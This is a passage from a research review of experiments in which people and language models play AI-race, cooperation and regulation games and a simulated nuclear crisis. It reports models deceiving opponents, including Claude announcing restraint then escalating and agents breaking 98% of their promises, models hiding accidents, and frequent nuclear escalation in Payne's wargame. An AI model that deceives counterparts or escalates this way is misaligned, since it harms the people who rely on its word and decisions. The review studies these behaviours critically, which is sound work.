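The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the choice of gamble and Unsafe play.

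After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han changed their model and added the 10% group, which the new model predicted would show a larger difference in behaviour. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. Its difference from each of the other groups is barely significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One figure caption reverses the direction of the difference, but the summary statistics are clear. The evidence is weak because the 10% group played later and had a different makeup. South Africans were 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

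### What players seemed to respond to

The findings behind the paper's title come from unplanned analyses. With enough such analyses, some results will look significant by chance, so these findings need to be tested in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that people copied their opponents. Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of choosing Unsafe. In a simple version of the model, the coefficient for the opponent's last move is 0.863, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In the fullest version, it is 0.607 for a player whose own last move was Safe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

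In another of their regressions, of the type they had preregistered, this coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.057). This regression allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others throughout the race. Some of what looks like copying may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, and the title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" overstates it. In the fullest regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.296, meaning that players chose Unsafe more the further behind they were. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant if the regression omits the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate changes sign, to about +0.17. When the regression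 estimates a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly *more*, though not significantly so.

The effect of position on a player's choices is hard to study in this game because Unsafe moves put players ahead. A leader is often a player who already prefers Unsafe, whether or not being in the lead affects their next choice.

People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later. The coefficient is 0.291 in a simple regression and 0.217 in the fullest one, where it is no longer significant at the 5% level. That regression explains little of the variation in people's choices. Pham and colleagues repeated it and matched the main coefficients to within 0.002. This makes a processing mistake unlikely, but it isn't a new test because they used the same data.

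### A model fitted afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to interpret these patterns. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

When players reliably copy whoever earns more, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at a 10% maximum risk, the copier that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe at 90%. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, this version predicts that players choose Unsafe 99.2% of the time at 10% risk, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. People actually chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

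Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very noisy to bring the model close to the data. In the best-fitting version, when a player compares itself with someone earning 20 points more, it switches to that person's strategy only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The model then gives moderate rates in all three groups, as observed. But the researchers chose the strategies and the amount of noise after seeing the data, so the fit doesn't confirm the model. The model also can't explain why falling behind would matter, because none of the four strategies responds to race position.

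### Checking that a player understands the game

The volunteers had to pass a test on the rules before playing. Pham and colleagues argue that language models need a similar check, because a model can return a valid move without tracking the state of the race. They call this check an audit and say researchers should do it before interpreting the model's play.

Their audit has 41 questions, which they put to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in varied forms to collect 685 answers.

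| What the question tests | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up one round's payoffs | 100.0% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules but not follow a race, and it would have passed an audit that tested only its knowledge of the rules. Showing it the result of the relevant calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%.

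One precedent is *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which researchers asked three models questions about the game and rewrote the prompt until most answers were at least 80% accurate.

Researchers also need to check their own software and theory. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, correct the first release of their study of seven models. A limit on answer length had made some models return blank answers, which the software recorded as moves. One of the games was the two-developer example, repeated for 15 rounds with messages between the players. The first release compared the models' play with the prediction that both players defect in every round. That prediction requires players to know which round is last, but nobody had told the models. In the valid answers, the models cooperated about nine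 times out of ten.

Pham and colleagues ran their full audit only on Qwen, not on the seven models whose play they compare with people's. Those models may understand the race much better. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with predictable habits. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same programs, and their moves suggest that they tracked the opponent in more detail. A model that can do this would probably follow the race better than Qwen did, though rock-paper-scissors has no growing lead or accumulating risk to track.

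### How the seven models played

In the two-player races, each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates for whole races at each level of risk:

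| Maximum risk | People (from round two) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average of 33% Unsafe choices implies that it also chose Safe nearly always at 60%. Two identical players who have to stick to one action would earn the most by following this pattern, since racing together earns less than playing Safe together once the risk passes about 13%. Pham and colleagues don't show that the model reasoned this way.

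The models were also less varied than people. A computer program sorted 760 players by their first five rounds into 11 common patterns, leaving about an eighth of the players unsorted. The 340 people showed all 11 patterns. All the Claude Opus 5 players fell into two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano players fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average rate, but half of its players fitted none of the patterns, so groups with similar averages can play very differently.

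The title, *Humans Are More Diverse*, is accurate but not very surprising, because running one model 60 times with the same prompt is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. A fairer comparison might use several models or give each player a different background.

Some models also seemed to react to different things than people did. The opponent's last move was the most useful clue to what a person would do next, with 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model. It had 51% of the weight for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which race position was the most useful clue.

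All of these results are exploratory, as Pham and colleagues say themselves.

### Changing the wording, the arithmetic and the number of players

A model's play also depends on how the researcher describes the game. Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. Going from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to their play. An assigned personality seems to work as an instruction, so it's a poor substitute for recruiting people who differ in their attitude to risk.

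In another test, the researchers gave Qwen the same game in eight different stories. When the story was a technology race, Qwen never played Unsafe, whatever the level of risk. In other stories, it played Unsafe up to about 33% of the time. The researchers also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a plain description of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. A player that understood the game would have no reason to play differently when the letters were swapped. But Qwen failed the comprehension test here too, and the design didn't fully separate the effect of the letters from the effect of repeating the race.

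Pham and colleagues also added a card to the prompt that worked out what each pair of moves would do to the player's payoff, progress and risk in that round. This had a smaller effect. Unsafe play rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, but the margins of error overlap, and average earnings hardly changed. The card may have drawn attention to the immediate gain, because it shows that Unsafe always gives the higher payoff in that round and leaves out how long the race will last.

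For races with three to five players, they used only the two OpenAI models:

| Number of players | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less cautious as players were added. The payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition. It also had no matching two-player race, so GPT-5.4-nano's much lower rate of 54% with two players isn't evidence that a third player makes it reckless.

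In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did choose Unsafe more often when it was behind, 33% of the time in last place compared with 20% in the lead. When the prompt described a bold executive, the order reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the bold players who chose Unsafe most had become the leaders, which is also a problem in interpreting the human data.

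### From volunteers and models to developers

Nobody has run this game with people who decide how fast an AI company moves. The closest evidence comes from experiments that compare ordinary participants with specialists in other fields. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reviews experiments on groups ranging from children to professionals and finds that the direction of an effect usually carries over from one group to another, but its size may not. So developers probably do respond to a rival's last move, especially since people do so in many other repeated games, but there is no reason to expect them to choose Unsafe 56% of the time.

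Research on political leaders gives only limited reassurance that they respond as the public does. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examines experiments run on both the public and political elites, such as politicians and military officers. The effects on the two groups clearly differed in only 19 of 162 cases, but most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group, so the results would look similar even if the groups think differently. In the 28 cases with a clear effect on the public, the effect on elites was different in 12.

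The experiment's set-up is probably a bigger problem than the choice of participants. A volunteer who suffers a setback loses a few pounds and harms nobody else, whereas a developer's accident could ruin the company, its rivals or people outside the industry, and being second in the race would not protect the company. Developers can also talk to each other, and they answer to investors and regulators. Some of these differences would make a developer more careful than a volunteer and others less, so the experiment can't give even a lower limit on how often developers would cut corners on safety.

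Language models are an even weaker guide if researchers use them as stand-ins for people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) finds that they reproduce the direction of an experiment's effects but do not reliably reproduce their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

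Something similar may have happened in the race game. People were no more careful at a 90% maximum than at 60%, but all three Gemini models chose Unsafe 8 to 18 points less often at 90%. With only 20 players per model at each level, some of that drop could be chance. A researcher who had tested only those models might have reported that the first planned hypothesis was correct.

Models are also worth studying even if they don't behave like people, because companies may let AI agents make decisions like these. A sentence about the executive's attitude can move a model from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, so a company would have to test its agent with the instructions it will receive.

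## Language models in high-stakes choices and games of regulation

The race game covers one situation in detail. GT-HarmBench, a benchmark by Cobben and colleagues, tests language models on hundreds of different situations, each with the incentives of a standard game but told as a realistic story. In one story, which closely resembles the two-developer example, the head of machine learning at an AI company must choose between finishing the safety work on a system that will run power grids and releasing it early, while a competitor faces the same choice.

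### From a list of risks to 1,535 stories

The stories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the register of 1,612 risks mentioned earlier. For each of the 604 risks that it had judged to involve strategic interaction, OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 listed every game that might fit, about three per risk. It then wrote a story for each of the resulting 1,816 pairs of risk and game, with about 300 words from each side's point of view and payoffs between −10 and 10. Finally, it graded the stories from 0 to 10 on realism and on how clearly they matched their game. The 1,535 stories that scored at least 8 on both made up the benchmark. (An earlier version by Cobben and colleagues had 2,009 scenarios, so its figures differ slightly.)

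People checked only 30 of the stories. Two members of the research team sorted these into the six types of game without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed on 26. This suggests that readers can recognise the game in a story, but not that the stories are realistic. An ordinary program confirmed that 1,530 of the stories had payoffs in the right order for their game, but it couldn't check whether the text conveyed those payoffs.

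### How 15 models chose

Each model read a story from one side and chose an action, then did the same from the other side without access to its first answer. The score is the share of stories in which the two choices together gave the highest total payoff.

| Game | Stories | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% and 92% |
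| Stag Hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| No Conflict (one action is best for everyone) | 28 | 100% | 96% and 100% |
| All stories | 1,535 | 61% | 33% and 87% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of games, which depends on how readily GPT-5.1 matched risks to each game. If all six games counted equally, the average would be 68%.

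Some of the other 39%, which Cobben and colleagues describe as failures to choose socially beneficial actions, did not involve a harmful choice. In the table, about a fifth of these failures are mismatches in Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, where either option would have been fine if both players had picked it. In Battle of the Sexes, the models matched no more often than two players tossing coins, who would match half the time.

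In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the differences between models matter more than the average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98% of the stories, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%. More capable models did not consistently do better. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 72% overall, while GPT-5.2 scored 63%. But when the researchers asked models to name the type of game, GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the six types. A model can score well without understanding the incentives, which is the same problem that the audit of the race game was meant to catch.

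The scores are at least stable. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 stories, an average of 92% of the answers matched the most common answer for that story.

### The same game with and without a story

When Cobben and colleagues added payoff numbers to the stories, which the models had so far seen without them, play became more self-interested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the share of best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the share of Nash equilibria rose by 7.7 points. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models changed most, and their shares of best outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast changed in the opposite direction.

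Removing the story had a much larger effect. When the models were given only the payoffs and two actions called A and B, both sides defected in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 went from nearly always cooperating to nearly always defecting. In Chicken, the average score barely changed, so removing the story does not simply make models more aggressive.

One explanation is that numbers make models reason more selfishly. Another is that the story includes consequences that the payoff table leaves out. In one story, a psychiatrist must decide whether to rush patients through the consent forms for a drug trial, while a colleague at another hospital makes the same choice. The payoffs count only what the two doctors gain or lose, but the story also mentions risks to the patients. A model that refuses to rush may be protecting the patients rather than cooperating with the colleague.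 The benchmark can't separate these motives, because in many of its stories the action that helps the other player also protects the public.

In their benchmark, CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues used payoffs without a high-stakes story and told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time in one-shot play, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. This fits the GT-HarmBench result for bare payoffs, but it would poorly predict how the same models answer a realistic request for advice.

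In Coordination games with visible payoffs, language models chose the same option 85% of the time, partly because they favoured whichever option came first. Shuffling the options lowered this rate by 10.5 points on average.

### Five ways to change the outcome

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether adding a few sentences to the prompt could lead six of the models to better outcomes. They tried five such additions, each in four wordings. In the table, "the good action" is the action a player takes in an outcome that serves both sides well.

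| Intervention | What the added text tells each player |
|---|---|
| Message | The other side says that it will take the good action |
| Contract | The other side has legally bound itself to take the good action |
| Mediator | A respected mediator recommends that you take the good action |
| Penalty | You have both signed a contract, and you will pay if you don't take the good action |
| Payment | The other side will pay you if you take the good action |

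Without any intervention, the six models reached the best outcome 62% of the time on average. All five interventions raised this average, by anywhere from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

The mediator's text gives the model instructions, whereas messages and contracts only describe what the other side will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that the other side will cooperate gives a self-interested player no reason to do the same.

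A self-interested player would ignore the mediator's advice in that game too, since following it is not a correlated equilibrium. The models must therefore have improved partly because they tend to follow advice or because of the reason given with it. In two of the four wordings, the mediator said that the good action "best balances organizational interests with systemic stability". The other two appealed to the mediator's track record or to ethics. Penalties and payments also point to a specific action, so naming the action can't fully explain why the mediator worked better. A useful control would have the mediator recommend the harmful action. If models followed that advice just as readily, the 31 points would be as much a sign that models can be manipulated as a gain in safety.

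In Chicken, messages and contracts made the worst outcome more common. Both sides chose the aggressive action in 6% of the stories without an intervention, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. This happens because, with the payoffs used earlier for Chicken, a developer that is sure its rival will choose Safe gets 5 from Unsafe and only 3 from Safe. But both developers receive the same assurance, so both choose Unsafe and get −5.

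This danger is realistic with messages, which bind nobody, but less so with contracts. If both sides had bound themselves to the safe action, neither could have chosen the aggressive one. In the experiment, each model read that the other side was bound but was itself still free to choose the aggressive action, so the 38% is weak evidence about enforceable agreements.

The contracts in CoopEval were closer to real ones. The models proposed payments based on each player's actions, voted on the proposals, and could accept or reject the winner. An accepted contract changed the payoffs. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, contracts raised the average from 0.07 to 0.80, the best result of any arrangement that Tewolde and colleagues tried. The two benchmarks used "contract" for different things, which is the main reason it was the weakest intervention in one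 and the strongest in the other.

Reputation helped much less in CoopEval. When models met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent history, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they also saw the histories of the partner's former partners. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the changed incentives obvious, whereas models have to interpret a history. Tewolde adds that the results are for particular versions of each arrangement, and that a reputation system with an agreed social norm might do better.

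### When different models meet

All the main GT-HarmBench scores come from self-play, in which one model makes both choices. Cobben and colleagues also paired different models by combining one model's answers for one side with another model's answers for the other. This needed no new runs, because no model had been told which model it was playing against.

The average fell from 63% in self-play to 57% when different models were paired. (The self-play figure is slightly higher here because the comparison leaves out unreadable answers.) The drop was largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at 13 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 44 points in that game, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 2.5. Most of this follows from arithmetic. A model that always cooperates scores 100% against itself and one that never does scores 0%, so they average 50% in self-play. Paired with each other, they never reach mutual cooperation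 and score 0%. In Battle of the Sexes, mixing models raised the score by 6 points, because two copies of one model often each chose their own preferred option.

These figures can't show how models react to each other. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announce their intentions, choose their actions and see the results over ten rounds. In one of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Each player gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one.

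A single Llama-4-Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 when it announced first, and the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and the others 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. It didn't learn to protect itself in ten rounds. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly what they did, because all of them ordered the expensive meal.

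Testing Llama only against copies of itself would not have revealed this weakness. In groups of five, Llama agents broke their announcements 98% of the time in the same game and still did better than GPT agents, because they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. A high rate of broken promises therefore doesn't always mean that one agent is taking advantage of the others.

Competition can also change which models are in use. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without any arrangement to support cooperation, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated, disappeared. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, it rose to 0.99 or higher. Favouring models that earned more therefore reduced or increased cooperation, depending on the rules.

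### Do the results carry over to larger games?

GT-HarmBench covers only symmetric games between two players who choose once and know each other's payoffs, and the models act as advisers, not as parties to the conflict. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect their findings to carry over to versions of the same dilemmas with more players or unequal players, because the conflict between individual and shared interests stays the same. They regard repeated games and games with private information as different regimes that the benchmark doesn't capture.

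They are right about repetition, which greatly raised cooperation in CoopEval without changing the payoffs in each round. The earlier models of safety warnings and secret progress support their view of private information, because which choices are stable in those models depends on what a developer's rival can observe or infer.

Their expectation about more players is only partly right. In CoopEval's three-player public goods game, each player still gains by contributing nothing, while all do better if everyone contributes. But several models did worse in it than in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even when told that play would continue. Two-player success rates also can't be applied to larger groups. If each player independently cooperates 70% of the time, two players both cooperate 49% of the time, but five players all cooperate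 only 17% of the time.

More players can also change the type of game. Cobben and colleagues suggest treating a two-player game as a larger game with everyone else's choices held fixed. Suppose five companies see the same dangerous flaw and one of them has to pay for a public warning. If three of them won't pay, the other two are in a game like Chicken, where each hopes the other will pay. If one of the three has already paid, the other two have no conflict. The type of two-player game therefore depends on what the other players do, which is often what a forecaster wants to know.

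Any symmetric game with two players and two actions has at least one stable cell, but the inspection game between a developer and a regulator has none. A model's score on symmetric games is therefore weak evidence of how it would play the inspection game, although Cobben and colleagues argue that a regulator and a company face the same underlying problem as the players in a symmetric game.

### Models as users, developers and regulators

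Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the users, developers and regulators in the game by Alalawi and colleagues. They ran it with FAIRGAME, software that turns a description of a game and its payoffs into prompts and records the models' choices. One model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles, and the players did not communicate. Both models are old, and GPT-4o in particular behaves differently from newer ones. In CoopEval's one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models nearly always defected.

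The one-shot games in which users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation give the clearest comparison with theory. The table shows the main outcome for each cost of enforcement.

| Cost of enforcement | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust, Safe, enforcement | Trust, Safe, enforcement | No trust, Unsafe, no enforcement |
| 5 | No trust, Unsafe, no enforcement | Trust, Safe, enforcement | No trust, Unsafe, no enforcement |

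Each model has the same main outcome in both rows, which is the only reason it matches the theory in one of them. A tenfold increase in enforcement cost should have had a large effect, because a cost of 5 is more than a regulator earns when people use AI.

When users couldn't see the regulator's reputation, the evolutionary model mostly predicted that they would trust anyway, while developers chose Unsafe and regulators did not enforce. When GPT-4o played the users, it usually refused to trust. When enforcement costs were high, it tended to refuse even if an unsafe system would still have left users better off than no AI. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that this reflects real distrust of AI in GPT-4o's training data, but misunderstanding the payoffs would produce the same behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o identified the best action and then chose at random to stay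 unpredictable.

Playing ten rounds did not reliably help. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators cooperated at first but became less cooperative, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell and then recovered. Only Mistral Large came close to the pattern Buscemi and colleagues had pointed to in other repeated games, where Safe development became more common.

Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict or lenient regulator, in the one-shot game with visible reputations and cheap enforcement. Without personalities, GPT-4o had mostly produced trust and Safe development in this game. With them, the main outcome for both models was usually no trust, Unsafe development and no enforcement, even though some personalities were cooperative. The researchers see the closer agreement between the two models as an advantage. But if strict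 and lenient regulators lead to much the same result, the change may come from adding any personality, whatever its content.

Newer work studies other questions instead of repeating this game with current models. In Shapira and colleagues' study of model releases, language models bargain and trade, but a calculation replaces the regulator. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) puts agents in government roles under three systems that distribute and oversee authority differently. It starts from the idea that failures may depend less on the model alone than on the institution around it. The CoopEval results fit this idea, since the same six models went from almost no cooperation to a great deal when the rules changed.

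### What such runs are evidence of

These runs are weak forecasts of how people would act. Neither GT-HarmBench nor the regulation game had human players for comparison. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) did, but only ten, in a repeated game with the same payoffs as the two-developer example. The paper also contradicts itself on whether people or models adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy.

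The runs are better evidence of how a model answers a particular kind of request. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of GT-HarmBench, cites the growing use of language models to support decision-makers as its motivation. A long story followed by a request for a recommendation is fairly realistic for that use, although an official would also ask follow-up questions and might reject the advice. The gap between 98% and 2% in the Prisoner's Dilemma is far too large to be chance. A ministry choosing between those two models would learn something useful from it, as long as its officials described their problems in words and not as a table of payoffs.

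An agent that acts on its own is a more distant case, because it would have tools, a memory, instructions from its owner, and partners whose behaviour it could observe. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a setting closer to an office, where a model loses nothing by helping a colleague and is instructed to help. Some failures in this setting can't come from a conflict of interest, so a benchmark of social dilemmas would miss them. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates of broken promises as estimates for deployed systems.

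The 39% in GT-HarmBench isn't the probability of a harm either, because the stories are not a random sample of the decisions officials or companies will face, and nobody knows how often such decisions come up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, calls for better probabilistic measures and a clearer account of what benchmarks can't measure.

Results for individual models also go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew two of the 15 models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs.

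## Language models in open-ended crisis simulations

In GT-HarmBench and the games of regulation, each model picked one of two actions, and the researchers had already assigned values to every combination of actions. Leaders in a real crisis have many more options and can't know the results in advance. In an open-ended simulation, a model chooses from a long menu or writes its own move. A program, a person or another language model then determines the result.

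Military planners call such exercises wargames. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes quantitative games, which have set types of moves, from qualitative ones, where players can respond however they like. Earlier attempts to automate wargames had focused on quantitative games. The paper introduces Snow Globe, software that can use language models for any stage of a qualitative game, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its test cases was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe a project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which people play alongside or against simulated characters.

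Without a payoff table, researchers can't calculate an equilibrium to compare with the models' play. They can only report what happened, which depends partly on who or what decided the outcomes.

### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

The most detailed recent example is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn has four steps:

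1. Each model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces an intention and separately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. A program compares the two actions and updates each side's territory and forces.

Both sides act at the same time, and each sees the other's announcement only on the next turn. An announcement therefore works through reputation, by affecting how much the opponent believes later ones.

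The 30 actions form an escalation ladder, an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The program shows the models only descriptions of the actions, but it gives each action a value between −95 (complete surrender) and 1000 (strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and cities). All-out conventional war is 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target is 450, and a threat to destroy major cities is 850. Actions at nuclear levels also have a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moves the action up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knows that the escalation was accidental.

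GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself.

### What the 95% counts

Accounts of Payne's study differ on what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95% of them. What Payne calls tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games, and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, a critical essay by Panda and Reddie (2026), wrongly gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but reports the figure for tactical use correctly.

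The label "tactical use" is too broad because it covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two threats, at 850 and 950. Payne notes three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. The figures for strategic war also include accidents, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents that no model chose.

Nuclear use also looks more frequent when counted by game than when counted by decision. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above after which the opponent had another turn. Even if both sides' last actions in every game were also that high, the total would be 70 out of 658 actions, or about one in ten.

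### Three models, with and without a deadline

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% of games | 64% of games | 79% of games |
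| Action close to the announced one | 72% of turns | 75% of turns | 50% of turns |
| Strategic nuclear war | Never | Twice, by accident | Once, by choice |

The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Its highest action in a typical game was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. The difference in its wins could be luck, since a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if deadlines had no effect. The change in its nuclear use is less likely to be luck, since it reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

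But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which put more pressure on the models. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Payne mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline, which suggests that the deadline matters, but the paper gives no figures for those rounds.

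Claude's announcements were reliable only at low levels of escalation. Its action matched its announcement 84% of the time below 200, but between 200 and 500 it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it later, and some of Claude's written reasoning supports this.

Some gaps between what a model announced and what its opponent saw came from accidents rather than deception. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign, valued at 725, and chose that action. An accident turned it into strategic nuclear war, so the opponent saw a much larger attack than GPT-5.2 had announced. Models that had accidents never told their opponents about them, although the prompt invited them to consider doing so.

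Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people rate highly. In an older study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested escalated, though rarely as far as nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief on the study from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one without this training, which fits Payne's idea. However, one model is little evidence, and it may have differed from the others in many ways. Panda and Reddie mistakenly describe Payne's hypothesis as an explanation of why the models escalate.

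### Scoring rules that reward escalation

After each turn, the side that chose the higher-valued action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two values. A side that leads by five points wins immediately. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy was almost four points behind on turn five but won on turn seven, when it threatened the other side's cities (850) and its opponent chose a lesser nuclear threat (350).

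Some of the game's rules restrain escalation. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, and a threat against cities counts as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. But a state that wins territory by nuclear attack still wins the game, and no game can end in a negotiated settlement.

This matters because no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, a finding Payne calls remarkable and somewhat alarming. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which the models chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. In a real crisis, a concession might prompt one in return, but in this game a side that concedes loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much. The models never saw the values, but they did see how territory changed after each turn, so the absence of concessions may partly reflect an accurate reading of the game.

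Payne's claim that nuclear threats rarely deter is also weaker than it looks. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere announcements. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. It doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary conventional moves, so these rates have no baseline.

### What the critics dispute

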